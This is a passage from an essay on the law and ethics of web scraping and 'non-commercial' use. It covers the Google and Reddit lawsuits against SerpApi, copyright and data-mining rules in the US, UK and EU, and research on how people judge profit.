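The lock is SearchGuard, which Google introduced in January 2025. When a search comes from an unfamiliar source, SearchGuard sends the browser a small piece of code that requests information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser sends this information without the user noticing, while most bulk scrapers cannot. According to Google, SerpApi disguises its queries as human ones, solves the test once and passes the permission it receives to many other machines.

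Google sued SerpApi in December 2025. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused SerpApi of overriding the choices of websites and copyright owners. In the complaint, Google (2025) also called SerpApi's conduct "free riding". Techdirt's *Google Built Its Empire Scraping The Web* (2025) argued that Google was trying to stop others from doing what had made it rich. Google answers that its own crawler obeys robots.txt and does not pretend to be a person.

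On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit in two parts. PPC Land explains that most search results consist of links and facts, and that the DMCA does not cover a lock on material without copyright. Google cannot bring its claim over those results again. Some results also include a panel with pictures that Google licenses from others. For these, Google had to show that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owners' authority, but it had told the court nothing about the terms of its licences.

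Google refiled in August and named four sources of authority, including its deal with Reddit and its own privacy policy. On 9 November the judge rejected all four but gave Google until 30 November to try a third time. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge has not ruled that SerpApi's scraping is lawful. She had agreed with Google that disguising automated queries in this way can count as bypassing a technical protection. Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, thinks Google has "talked themselves into a little bit of a corner" (quoted by Novaknown). To win, Google must describe its results as full of other people's copyrighted work.

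Reddit's case went better. It sued SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity, whose AI answers questions with material from the web. Reddit blocks scrapers on its own site, so the scrapers took its users' posts from Google's results. Reddit (2025) alleges that the three scraping companies opened almost three billion such results pages in two weeks of July 2025. To test Perplexity, Reddit also published a post that only Google's crawler could reach. Reddit says Perplexity's answers contained the post within hours.

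On 31 July 2026, eleven days after Google's first defeat, a federal judge in New York let most of Reddit's DMCA claims continue. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge distinguished the two cases by each company's claimed authority for the lock. Google had alleged only that it held licences, while Reddit described specific limits in its agreement with Google and a duty to protect its content from unauthorised access.

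The claims also covered different material. Google's original claims covered search results in general, including plain links and facts. Reddit's claims covered extracts from posts, often several sentences long, and the judge found it plausible that at least some were creative enough for copyright. Reddit also claimed copyright in tens of thousands of posts and comments of its own.

The rulings thus differed mainly because of what each company owned and told the court, and SerpApi's conduct was much the same in both cases. The two judges may also disagree about how much detail a complaint needs. When Google refiled, it relied on Reddit's description of the two companies' agreement and still lost. SerpApi (2026) had objected in its motion that Google never showed the court the agreement's text, and that Reddit's users, not Reddit, own most of the posts. Neither ruling binds the other court,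 and neither case has reached trial.

SerpApi and Perplexity argued in New York that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that any person can open. The judge rejected this argument, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses face recognition to let in residents but not other visitors. A robots.txt file, by contrast, only states a request. Search Engine Journal reports that in December 2025 another New York judge dismissed a DMCA claim against OpenAI over robots.txt because the publisher had not plausibly shown that the file controls access. A site that wants the DMCA's protection therefore needs a barrier with copyrighted material behind it.

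Money mattered little to either ruling. Gonzalez Rogers held that a company can be liable for offering a way around a lock even if it doesn't sell it. The New York judge dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because copyright law overrides them, which leaves little room for Pitney's complaint about reaping where one has not sown. The DMCA does make one distinction based on money, which is that breaking a lock is a crime only if someone does it wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

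### Is scraping only fast reading?

The comparison with reading works well for a few prices but poorly for a whole site. At three minutes a page, a person would need 250 hours to read all 5,000 recipes and would forget most of them, while a script can save complete copies in under two days. A person who looked at one Google results page every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 950 years to get through the three billion pages in Reddit's complaint.

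A complete copy also allows things that reading does not. Its owner can search 5,000 pages for one person's name and gather every comment that person left. The owner can also publish the whole collection, and people may then use it instead of the source. The copy remains after an author deletes the original post. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge in Reddit's case took this seriously, because people write more openly about addiction or mental health if they know they can delete the post later. A program also skips the advertisements that pay for the page, which a reader would see.

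Defenders reply that these objections are to particular uses, and that each has its own remedy. Copyright law covers republication, privacy law covers profiles of individuals, and a site can sue a scraper that impairs its servers. They add that scraping is often valuable because of its scale, since nobody could compare prices in a thousand shops or build a search engine by hand.

The point about scale is right, but it implies that scraping is more than fast reading. If copying a whole site creates benefits that no reader could produce, it can also create harms on that scale. Permission to read does not settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms. For a list of bread prices they usually do, since the shops lose little and shoppers gain. For personal posts, the separate remedies depend on people finding out who has copied their posts.

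Free scraping may also leave fewer pages open. When X began hiding posts from logged-out visitors in 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, blamed scrapers. If the recipe site did the same, the reader with her meal plan (a) would have to create an account and accept its terms before she could see any recipes.

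## What counts as commercial use

Anyone who draws the line at commercialisation needs a way to tell which uses are commercial. People use the word in at least five senses:

1. Motive: the user copies in order to make money.
2. Organisation: the user is a business, as opposed to a private person, a charity or a university.
3. Sale: someone pays for the copy or for something made from it.
4. Saved price: the user gets for nothing what others normally pay for.
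5. Competition: the result draws customers or readers away from the source.

A use is often commercial in one sense but not in another. A bakery that prints a recipe for its staff lunch is a business, but it does not sell the lunch. A charity that sells a cookbook of scraped recipes to pay for a shelter makes sales without being a business. The table applies each sense to the recipe ladder and to the reader who sells her meal plan to a neighbour.

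| | Motive | Organisation | Sale | Saved price | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Own plan | No | No | No | No, readers pay nothing | Hardly |
| (b) Friends | No | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Plan sold to a neighbour for $5 | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not | Hardly |
| (c) Free dataset | No | No | No | Yes, if such sites sell bulk copies | It could |
| (d) App with ads | Yes | No | Only of advertising space | Yes, if apps usually pay for recipes | Yes |
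| (e) Subscription | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if apps usually pay for recipes | Yes, for subscribers |
| (f) AI training | Usually | Yes | Usually, of access to the model | Yes, if developers usually pay | Depends on what users ask of it |

All five senses treat (a) and (b) as non-commercial, but they differ on where commercial use begins. For someone who thinks of competition, it may begin with the free dataset (c). Judged by motive, it begins with the app with advertisements (d), as it usually does on the commercialisation view. If a sale means that users pay, it begins with the subscription app (e), and if only businesses count, it begins with the AI company (f). A site owner who writes "non-commercial use only" could mean any of these.

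Organisation is the easiest of the five to check, but it is a poor guide to how the content is used. If the maker of the subscription app registers a company, she becomes a commercial user without changing anything in the app. Motive is harder to check, since the maker of the free dataset may be hoping it will get her a job.

### How the US test developed

US copyright law mentions commercial purpose in the first fair use factor but does not define it. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax recorder because people used it to copy television programmes at home. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that recording a programme to watch it later was fair use. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that commercial copying was presumptively unfair, but that a copyright owner challenging non-commercial copying had to show it was likely to do harm. Sony sold the recorders for profit,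 but Stevens considered the purpose of the viewers who made the copies.

The Court also rejected the argument that home taping was commercial because people who taped films would not buy them. The law professor Laurence Tribe had made this argument in a memorandum to Congress, adding that a jewel thief is no less a thief for wearing the jewels instead of selling them. The Court answered that a thief deprives the owner of the jewels, while a viewer who records a broadcast takes nothing comparable.

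A year later, the price that a user avoids paying became central in *Harper and Row v. Nation*. *The Nation*, a political magazine, had obtained the unpublished memoirs of former president Gerald Ford and printed an article that included about 300 words of his prose. *Time*, which had agreed to pay $25,000 for the right to print extracts first, then cancelled the agreement and withheld the second half of the fee. *The Nation* argued that it was reporting news, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought the important question was whether the magazine stood to profit from the material "without paying the customary price", not whether money was its only motive.

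This test is easy to apply to the reader with the meal plan (a), because people customarily pay nothing to save a recipe. It is harder to apply to the app, since the answer depends on whether other apps pay. The test also makes commercial use depend on custom. If recipe sites began to sell personal archives for a dollar each, the reader's folder would start to look like something she should have paid for, even though she was doing the same thing as before.

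The presumption against commercial copying lasted ten years, until *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" on an album that sold nearly a quarter of a million copies. An appeals court relied on *Sony* to rule against the group, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice David Souter pointed out that Congress had listed criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as typical fair uses, and that Americans generally do these things for profit. A presumption against commercial use would therefore count against most of them. A commercial purpose still counts against the copier, but it matters less the more the new work adds to the original.

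Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025) are law professors who supported Thomson Reuters against Ross. In *Brief for Amici Curiae*, they quote the Court's warning in *Campbell* against "bright-line rules" to argue for looking at Ross's conduct as a whole. The warning is equally a reason not to expect US law to draw a simple line between commercial and non-commercial use.

A federal appeals court in New York considered the organisation test in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, also decided in 1994. Texaco employed several hundred scientists, who photocopied articles from journals the company subscribed to. For the trial, the two sides picked one of them at random, the chemical engineer Donald Chickering, and examined his copies of eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*. Texaco did not sell the copies. The appeals court thought the trial judge had given too much weight to Texaco's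 profit-making status, when the company's gain from the copying was at most indirect.

Texaco still lost. Chickering had filed most of the copies for possible later use, which gave him his own set of articles without another subscription. The publishers also sold photocopying licences through a clearing house, and Texaco had not paid for these copies. The court expressly left open whether a person copying for her own research would infringe, and suggested that she might well not. An independent chemist who copied the same eight articles for her own research could therefore be in a better position than Chickering, even though neither sold anything.

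Judge Dennis Jacobs objected in dissent that the reasoning was circular, because the publishers lost a licence fee only if Texaco needed a licence. The same dispute has arisen again over AI training. Judge Alsup held in the Anthropic case that authors have no right to a market in training licences, while Aistars and colleagues argue that the reasoning is not circular because such a market already exists.

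The broadest reading of "commercial" came in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), where a federal appeals court in California held that people who exchanged songs over the internet were making commercial use of them, even though no money changed hands, because they saved the cost of buying the music. By that reasoning, even the free dataset (c) would count as commercial use if the people who downloaded it would otherwise have paid for the recipes.

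In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court decided whether the use was commercial by looking at the specific licence in dispute. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith had taken a portrait of the musician Prince, and in 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 so that Andy Warhol could base one illustration on it. Warhol made a series. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed another picture from the series to the magazine's publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing. The foundation is a non-profit, but the Court treated the licence as commercial. It held that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith because both pictures served to illustrate magazine articles about Prince.

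The Court gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the series. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that the foundation might have had a good defence if it had hung the picture in a non-profit museum. On this approach, the status of a scraped file depends on how it is used. The same 5,000 recipes might be non-commercial while the person who scraped them studies them and commercial once she puts them in an app. The Third Circuit likewise gave commercial use significant weight against Ross but not against UpCodes.

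### Research and private copying in the UK

British law draws a much firmer line on commercial use, but it protects researchers, not private people in general. Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, added in 2014, lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis if her "sole purpose" is non-commercial research. She must acknowledge the source where practical, and she needs the owner's permission to pass the copy to anyone else or use it for anything other than that research. If she meets these conditions, a contract such as the recipe site's terms cannot stop her from making the copy.

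Whether the section applies depends on the purpose of the use, not the kind of institution. An amateur may therefore qualify, and a university may not if it mines recipes to develop a product for a food company. According to the University of Sheffield's guide for its researchers, *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, the section excludes any purpose that is even indirectly profit-making. The guide adds that researchers can normally publish their findings, such as how often a word occurs, but not the copied texts. *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023), an article by the law firm Bristows, describes the exception as very narrow.

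An older exception, in section 29 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, covers fair dealing for non-commercial research and for private study. It once covered commercial research too. According to Stevens & Bolton's *Fair dealing v fair use*, the UK confined it to non-commercial purposes on 31 October 2003 in response to an EU directive.

Neither section clearly covers the reader's meal plan (a). Choosing dinners for a month is hardly research. For private study, the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) says people "must be genuinely studying", as they would on a college course, and may copy only limited extracts. The UK had an exception for personal copies of lawfully acquired music, films and books, but the High Court struck it down in 2015, less than a year after it came into force.

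The reader may still copy the unprotected ingredients and plain directions, and the site's own terms allow personal use. But if she also saves the photographs and the cooks' writing, she depends mainly on the site's permission. A scientist who mines all 5,000 pages has a right that the site cannot take away by contract. Parliament evidently started with a privilege for research, which it kept businesses from using for profit, rather than with a general distinction between personal and commercial use.

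The UK government has twice considered removing the non-commercial limit on data mining. In 2022 it announced an exception for data mining for any purpose, which it dropped the following year. In December 2024 it consulted on a proposal to let anyone mine works they could lawfully access, for profit or not, unless the owner opted out. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records 11,520 responses to the consultation. Only 3 percent favoured this option, and 10 percent wanted to leave the law as it was. Many creators thought opting out would be impractical, while several AI developers expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would be of little use.

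In that report, published in March 2026, the government gave up its preference for the opt-out plan and postponed any reform. On 27 August it answered Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a law requiring AI companies to disclose their training data. It repeated that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable. Section 29A therefore keeps its non-commercial limit for now.

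### Organisations and opt-outs in the EU

The EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, that mine works for scientific research. A research organisation must work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It may work with companies, but a company that controls it must not get preferential access to the results. Rights holders cannot opt out of this exception or forbid the mining by contract.

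Article 4 applies to everyone else and covers any purpose, including profit. The owner can opt out, but for online material must do so in a machine-readable form. Both articles require lawful access. They distinguish mainly by type of organisation, and the same rules apply to a hobbyist and an AI company.

Suppose a retired baker wants to count how many of the site's 5,000 recipes use rye flour, purely out of interest in the history of bread. In the UK, section 29A probably protects her if her project counts as research. In the EU, she has to rely on Article 4 because she is not a research organisation, and the site can stop her with a machine-readable opt-out. A university could ignore the same opt-out, even if a flour company was its partner in the study.

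The EU's private copying exception is closer to the popular view. An earlier directive, from 2001, allows member states to let individuals copy works for private use and for ends that are "neither directly nor indirectly commercial". Copyright owners must receive fair compensation, which many countries collect through a levy like Germany's. In a country that has adopted the exception, it covers the meal plan (a) but not the copy sold to a neighbour for five dollars.

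However, the separate EU right that protects investment in databases has a private copying exception only for non-electronic databases. If the recipe site qualifies for that right, a reader who saves a substantial part of it may infringe, even if she never shows the copy to anyone.

According to the UK Government, Singapore's data mining exception makes no distinction between commercial and non-commercial use. Japan doesn't make that distinction either. Its rule depends on whether the user means to enjoy the ideas and feelings expressed in the work, or to let others enjoy them, and whether the use unreasonably harms the owner.

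### Company research under data protection law

"Research" has a broader meaning in EU data protection law than in UK copyright law. The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for scientific research, such as those on how long an organisation may keep personal data, and its preamble expressly includes privately funded research. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together EU privacy regulators, published draft guidance on these rules, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, and asked for comments by 25 June.

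The EDPB's draft guidelines apply to academic, public-sector and commercial research, including research that uses AI or reuses personal data, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*, write that the draft introduces six indicative factors for deciding whether a project counts as scientific. A project can qualify even if a company runs it.

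A food manufacturer that studied the recipe site's comments to learn how people with coeliac disease bake could thus be doing scientific research under data protection law but commercial research under section 29A. Counting as scientific research would not by itself make the project lawful, since the comments include health data, which has stronger protection.

### What people mean by "noncommercial"

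Creative Commons is a non-profit that publishes free standard licences for sharing creative work. Several of its licences forbid uses that are "primarily intended for or directed toward commercial advantage or private monetary compensation". The current version, from 2013, leaves out the word "private". These licences allow file swapping without payment, which Creative Commons included partly because of the Napster ruling.

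Two German courts disagreed about what counted as non-commercial use under the same licence. The website of Deutschlandradio, a public broadcaster that carries no advertising, showed a photograph licensed for non-commercial use. In 2014 a court in Cologne held that only purely private use was non-commercial. Later that year an appeals court rejected this reading because the licence did not clearly exclude public broadcasters. The photographer still won on another point because Deutschlandradio had cropped the picture and cut off his name.

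Creative Commons' *Defining "Noncommercial"* (2009) examined what the public understood by the term. A market research firm first held discussions with more than 90 people. They could not agree on a definition, though one participant said that "noncommercial is really non-compete". They did agree on nine factors that mattered, including who the user is and whether the use makes money, carries advertising or affects the market.

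The firm then surveyed two samples of American internet users online, 1,000 people who had created content in the past year and 1,005 who had used it. It asked them to rate various uses from 1, definitely noncommercial, to 100, definitely commercial. The average ratings included these:

| Use of the work | Creators | Users |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes money | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| With online advertising | 82.6 | 84.6 |
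| With advertising that only covers hosting costs | 74.0 | 80.2 |
| With advertising that earns the user nothing | 57.2 | 64.2 |
| By a school that charges tuition | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| By a school that does not charge tuition | 33.5 | 44.0 |
| For a charitable purpose or public good | 34.1 | 45.0 |
| By one person, at home or with friends | 24.3 | 16.0 |

Creators and users agreed closely about money and advertising. By their ratings, the app with advertisements (d) is clearly commercial, even though its users pay nothing. They differed more about charities, schools and cost recovery. For example, 60 percent of users said a use that made just enough money to pay for copying and distribution was definitely commercial, compared with 47 percent of creators.

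Users generally rated uses as more commercial than creators did, except for private use, which users rated as less commercial. People who earned money from their own creative work or from using other people's tended to rate uses as less commercial than people who earned nothing.

The ratings depended partly on context. Use by a government body averaged 64.4 among creators and 74.3 among users when it appeared in a list of uses by organisations, but 57.8 and 61.6 when it appeared in a list of charitable uses. Even charitable use by a non-profit was not guaranteed a low rating, and only 13 percent of creators and 23 percent of users thought it was definitely noncommercial.

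More than seven in ten respondents who offered their own definition thought other people understood the difference between commercial and noncommercial use as they did. When shown the licence's definition, 87 percent of creators and 85 percent of users considered it the same as, or compatible with, their own. Some of them had probably misunderstood it, because most respondents believed that a noncommercial use could not make any money, whereas the licence forbids only uses *primarily* aimed at money or commercial advantage.

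The survey is good evidence of how ordinary Americans used the word in 2008 and 2009, but its respondents belonged to a panel of people who took surveys for rewards, and only 5 or 6 percent of those invited took part. They were also judging the reuse of songs, photographs and texts in general, years before companies trained large AI models on scraped pages.

### Whether the line survives

Deciding what counts as commercial use is difficult partly because "commercial" has borderline cases, as most useful words do. Even people who agree that it means making money may disagree about an app whose advertisements only pay for its server. But private use at home and uses that make money are about 70 points apart on the Creative Commons scale, and a rule that separates them can work well even if people argue about the cases in between.

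Vagueness keeps cautious people away from the whole area. A participant in the discussions said of databases under such licences that "even a whiff of noncommercial and companies will not use it". Others ask first. In a separate poll of people who followed the organisation's work, half of the creators had been asked whether a particular use was acceptable. Asking is manageable for a photographer with one picture, but not for a company that scrapes millions of pages.

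The five different senses of "commercial" are a more serious problem. The free dataset (c) is clearly non-commercial if commerce means sales, but may be clearly commercial if it means saving people money they would otherwise have paid. The dataset is therefore not a borderline case like the app that only covers its costs. A more exact rule about money would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides are applying different tests.

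Defenders of the commercialisation view can avoid vagueness by choosing one sense of "commercial" and keeping to it. The survey suggests that most people take the word to mean making money, including from advertising. That puts the line at (d), though cases of cost recovery remain unclear. Once defenders have chosen a sense, however, they cannot cite every law that mentions commerce in their support. *Harper and Row* depended on the failure to pay a price, and Article 3 depends on the kind of organisation, so neither shows that copying is wrong because it makes money.

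The recipe site could avoid much of the trouble by replacing "personal, non-commercial use" with terms that name specific acts. The terms could allow readers to save up to 100 recipes, and forbid them to republish the collection, sell it or put advertisements beside it. The reader with 40 recipes would then know that she was within the terms, and the maker of the free dataset would know that publishing it broke them.

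## Whether making money is itself what people object to

Most people in the Creative Commons survey thought a use that makes any money is commercial, but that leaves open whether the money makes the use wrong. Money usually comes with other things people might mind, such as a larger audience or fewer visits to the source. Imagining two apps that differ only in their income helps separate objections to the money from objections to these other effects.

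Nora and Ines each copy all 5,000 recipes from a recipe site and build the same free app. Each app has 50,000 users and takes 200,000 visits a month, worth $2,000, away from the site. Nora shows advertisements and makes a profit of $1,500 a month, while Ines shows none and pays for her server out of her savings.

If making money from other people's pages is wrong in itself, Nora has done something worse than Ines. Under the harm view and the permission argument, their cases are alike, because the site loses the same amount in each and neither of them asked permission.

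Two changes to Nora's case can show what someone dislikes about it. In the first, she gives the $1,500 to a food bank every month. Someone who no longer minds was objecting to her personal gain. In the second, she pays it to the site and the cooks instead. Someone who is satisfied only by this version was objecting to unpaid use. Someone who minds both versions as much as the original may be objecting to the money itself or to the copying. If it is the copying, Ines's app should bother them just as much.

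In *Markets without Limits* (2016), the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that if people may do something for free, they may also do it for money. On their principle, Nora's app is wrong only if Ines's is. A defender of the commercialisation view might reply that someone who borrows a friend's car for the weekend may give people lifts but may not run a taxi service, even if the car covers the same distance with the same passengers. That seems right, but only because the friend would not have agreed to the taxi service. If she had ruled out passengers altogether, the free lifts would have been wrong too. The example therefore supports the owner's right to set conditions, which is the permission argument again.

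### Exploitation

A better reason for singling out Nora would explain why her income gives the site a claim on her. One possible reason is that she is exploiting the site. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer describes exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and he argues that the victim need not end up worse off. Suppose a motorist is stuck in a snowdrift, and the driver of the only tow truck for miles charges him ten times the usual price. The motorist is better off than if he had spent the night in his car, but the tow truck driver has still exploited him.

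Exploitation requires the exploiter to gain, so the theory seems to separate Nora from Ines. The argument against Nora would have three steps:

1. She gains $1,500 a month.
2. The gain comes from work that the site and the cooks did.
3. She pays them less than a fair price for it.

The third step is the hardest to establish. For Wertheimer, a fair price is roughly the one the two sides would agree on in a competitive market, where neither could profit from the other's desperation. Thousands of websites publish bread recipes, and nobody owns a list of ingredients, so the competitive price of plain recipes might be close to zero. In that case, Nora owes almost nothing. If recipe sites normally license a collection for $500, she owes $500, but then Ines has also taken a $500 collection without paying.

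Ines may also gain admirers or a job as a programmer from her app. Wertheimer's account covers any advantage, so it treats money no differently from these.

People also often benefit from others' effort without exploiting them. A driver in thick fog may follow the tail lights of the car ahead. If he is a taxi driver with a passenger, he earns money with the help of the other driver's care and eyesight, and nobody thinks he owes her part of the fare. Nora's case differs because she draws readers away from the site, but Ines does that too.

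The charge of exploitation is more convincing when the person whose content was scraped has little power. A home cook cannot realistically bargain with a large company or sue it, and the company may count on that. This is a reason to judge an AI company more harshly than a hobbyist, although it concerns the company's power more than its income.

### Fair play

A second theory comes from H. L. A. Hart's essay "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). Suppose farmers take turns clearing an irrigation ditch, but one who waters his fields from it never takes a turn. Hart thought people who accept restrictions for a common benefit have a right to expect the same from others who share the benefit. John Rawls, who called this the duty of fair play, added that the arrangement must be just and that people must have accepted its benefits or used its opportunities.

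Robert Nozick argued against the idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system and assigns each resident one day a year to entertain the others with records, stories and news. Nozick thought that a resident who had enjoyed listening from his window would not have to give up a day when his turn came. He argued that people cannot create a debt by giving someone a benefit and then demanding payment.

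Nozick's objection is a poor defence of scraping. In 1979 the philosopher A. John Simmons distinguished benefits that people accept from benefits they merely receive. Nozick's resident at the window did little more than receive a benefit, but Nora wrote a program to fetch 5,000 pages, so she can't reasonably claim that the site forced its recipes on her.

A more serious difficulty is finding the cooperative scheme. The recipe site publishes for its own profit and doesn't restrain itself for the sake of other websites. There may be a looser arrangement in which sites offer free pages and visitors put up with advertisements. If so, Nora breaks it, but so do Ines and the reader with her meal plan (a), whose script skips the advertisements on 40 pages. Wikipedia is closer to Hart's model because its volunteers share the work under common rules, but those rules let anyone sell the articles as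 long as they credit the source and pass on the same freedom to others.

Money can still matter in a limited way under fair play. If people should contribute in proportion to what they gain, Nora owes more than Ines. A contribution of 10 percent of income would cost Nora $150 a month and Ines nothing. This is a reasonable defence of a royalty like the one India's committee proposed. But it uses income only to measure how much someone owes, and it would be odd to say that Nora had acted wrongly if she paid her $150.

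### Small harms that add up

Derek Parfit's argument about tiny effects is another way to tell the two apps apart. In his best-known example, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that adds to the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can notice the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause agony, and Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly.

Nora's and Ines's apps burden the site equally, so comparing them requires considering who might copy them. If other developers see Nora earning $1,500 a month, a dozen may build similar apps, while few people would copy Ines at their own expense. Nora's app may therefore be one of many that together ruin the site. This argument depends on a forecast, though, and free projects also attract imitators, as the dataset of Bluesky posts did.

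The argument also applies to private copying. If each reader costs the site four cents, 50,000 people who each save 40 recipes in the same month cost it as much as Nora's app does. Anyone who condemns Nora for her part in a collective harm must explain why the readers are not also to blame.

The usual explanation is that the readers gain more than the site loses. If a saved copy spares a reader one minute, and her time is worth $15 an hour, she gains 25 cents, and 50,000 readers gain $12,500. Parfit's example has no such benefit to weigh against the pain. But the users of both apps also save time, so the same explanation defends Nora and Ines. A critic could object that it is unfair for the site to bear the whole loss while other people gain, but that objection applies to the readers too.

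### How people judge profit

Income isn't decisive under any of these theories, but many people would probably still think worse of Nora. In *Anti-Profit Beliefs*, Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017) concluded from seven studies of how people react to profit in other settings that Americans tend to see business profit as necessarily in conflict with the good of society.

The first two studies concerned real firms and industries. *The Psychology of People Against Profit*, a Bet On It post about an earlier draft, reports that participants rated 40 firms from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. The more profitable they thought a firm was, the less they believed it contributed to society. The correlation was −0.62 for firms and −0.67 for industries, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. These figures cannot isolate the effect of profit, since credit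 card companies and solar energy firms, which landed near opposite ends of the ratings, differ in many other ways.

A later study came closer to the comparison between Nora and Ines. The researchers described imaginary organisations and changed only whether they called each one a "for-profit corporation" or a "non-profit organization". The draft used five organisations:

- one that asks volunteers to donate blood plasma and sells it to hospitals
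- one that buys handmade jewellery and crafts from poor artisans in developing countries and sells them at high margins in rich ones
- one that buys the rights to new medical technologies from their inventors, develops them and sells them to hospitals
- one that lends small sums to poor people in developing countries at high interest
- one that sells Fair Trade coffee at higher prices so that small farmers earn more

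The plasma organisation is most like a scraper because it gets its material for free and charges others for it. Jarrett (2017), in *We have an ingrained anti-profit bias that blinds us*, reports that in the published version, people thought the same organisation, doing the same things, was more likely to harm society and less likely to benefit it when it was described as for-profit.

This is good evidence that the word "profit" changes people's judgements, but the participants were rating harm and benefit, not profit itself, and they expected more harm from the for-profit version. If people think about Nora the same way, they may assume, even without being told so, that her app does more damage than Ines's. The label is also somewhat informative, because a corporation can pay its surplus to its owners, while a non-profit has to put it back into its work. So it isn't foolish to guess that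 the artisans would get less from a corporation.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues regard the distrust of profit as largely a mistake. In their last three studies, they prompted some participants to think about the long run, when a firm must improve its products and protect its reputation to stay profitable. These participants judged profit less harshly. Prompts about the short run had no effect, which suggests that people already think about the short run. Jarrett adds that the distrust generally appeared regardless of people's politics or knowledge of economics.

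The economists' defence of profit fits scraping less well than it fits most business. A firm usually has to offer something to both its customers and its suppliers. Nora has to please her users but not the recipe site, which gets nothing from her and cannot easily stop supplying her. Some distrust of her profit may therefore be justified even if people are too suspicious of profit in general.

The participants were Americans who took part online, and none of the draft's five imaginary organisations scraped anything. FORRT's *Anti-profit beliefs*, an entry in a replication database, lists one attempted replication, by Parsons and colleagues in 2021, with a mixed outcome. The result it quotes concerns a prompt about markets, so it does little to show how reliable the comparison of labels is.

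Other research suggests that people use an organisation's legal form to guess where their money will go. NextBillion's *Public Favors Nonprofit over For-profit Social Enterprise* (2017) describes a study in which people gave 40 percent less to a literacy organisation when they believed it was a for-profit company with a social mission. In another study, nearly two out of three people chose to buy a notepad from a non-profit instead of such a company. When the researchers said that the non-profit was known for excessive spending, most people chose the company, which suggests that they cared more about waste than about profit.

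### When a good deed also pays

Nora's app is a little like a charity because it gives people free recipes. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) found that people can judge a good deed that also benefits the doer more harshly than an ordinary selfish act. In their first experiment, a man volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection. People rated his morality 4.75 out of 9 if she worked at a homeless shelter and 5.62 if she worked at a coffee shop. A third group read both versions and rated the two men about equally, so people may judge the shelter volunteer more harshly only when they see his case alone.

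In the second experiment, participants imagined hiring a promoter, Daniel P., whose for-profit firm kept a share of the money it raised. He usually raised more than a cheaper rival, even after his fee. Participants who imagined running a charity were willing to give up about $173,000 on average to avoid hiring him, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined running a corporation seeking money from investors. The corporate group also rated him as more moral, at 6.24 compared with 5.53. Newman and Cain note that participants did not generally see seeking profit as bad, since the same profit bothered them less in business.

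The fourth experiment used a real campaign by the clothing company Gap, which gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease. Everyone read about Gap, but the researchers varied what they said about the campaign. The average ratings, again out of 9, were as follows:

| What participants read about the campaign | Liking for the company | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.74 | 5.86 |
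| Gap gives half the profits to charity | 5.91 | 7.12 |
| The same, and Gap keeps the other half | 5.16 | 5.93 |
| The same, with a reminder that Gap need not have given anything | 5.83 | 6.91 |

Mentioning profit cancelled the boost that the campaign had given Gap's morality rating but did not lower the rating further. People liked Gap less, however, than if they had never heard of its donations. Adding a single sentence restored most of what the company had lost, so these judgements are not very stable.

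Newman and Cain explain the pattern by saying that people compare a profitable good deed with the same deed done for nothing, but don't think to compare a merely selfish act with the good the person could have done. If that is right, people may judge Nora more harshly because they compare her with Ines, while the owner of an openly commercial cookbook company would avoid that comparison. They might judge Nora less harshly if she reminded them that she could have charged for the app.

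These findings have held up better than most in this area. *Tainted altruism*, a later paper by another team, repeated the second and third experiments with 501 people, a sample meant to be fairly representative of the US population, and confirmed the original results in considerable detail. But the experiments concern people who profit from doing good. Many people would deny that copying a website is a good deed, so they would give no credit for it that profit could reduce.

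### What people say about uses of their data

Surveys about personal data are closer to scraping. Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak, in *When research is the context*, surveyed 1,212 American users of dating apps, Instagram and Reddit in September 2020. Each participant read 35 short scenarios in which someone collected data from the platform. The researchers randomly varied who collected it, what it was, what it was for, and whether users knew. Participants rated how appropriate and how concerning each use was, from 0 to 100. The average ratings for appropriateness included these:

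| Who collects the data | Dating apps | Instagram | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology researchers | 68.4 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
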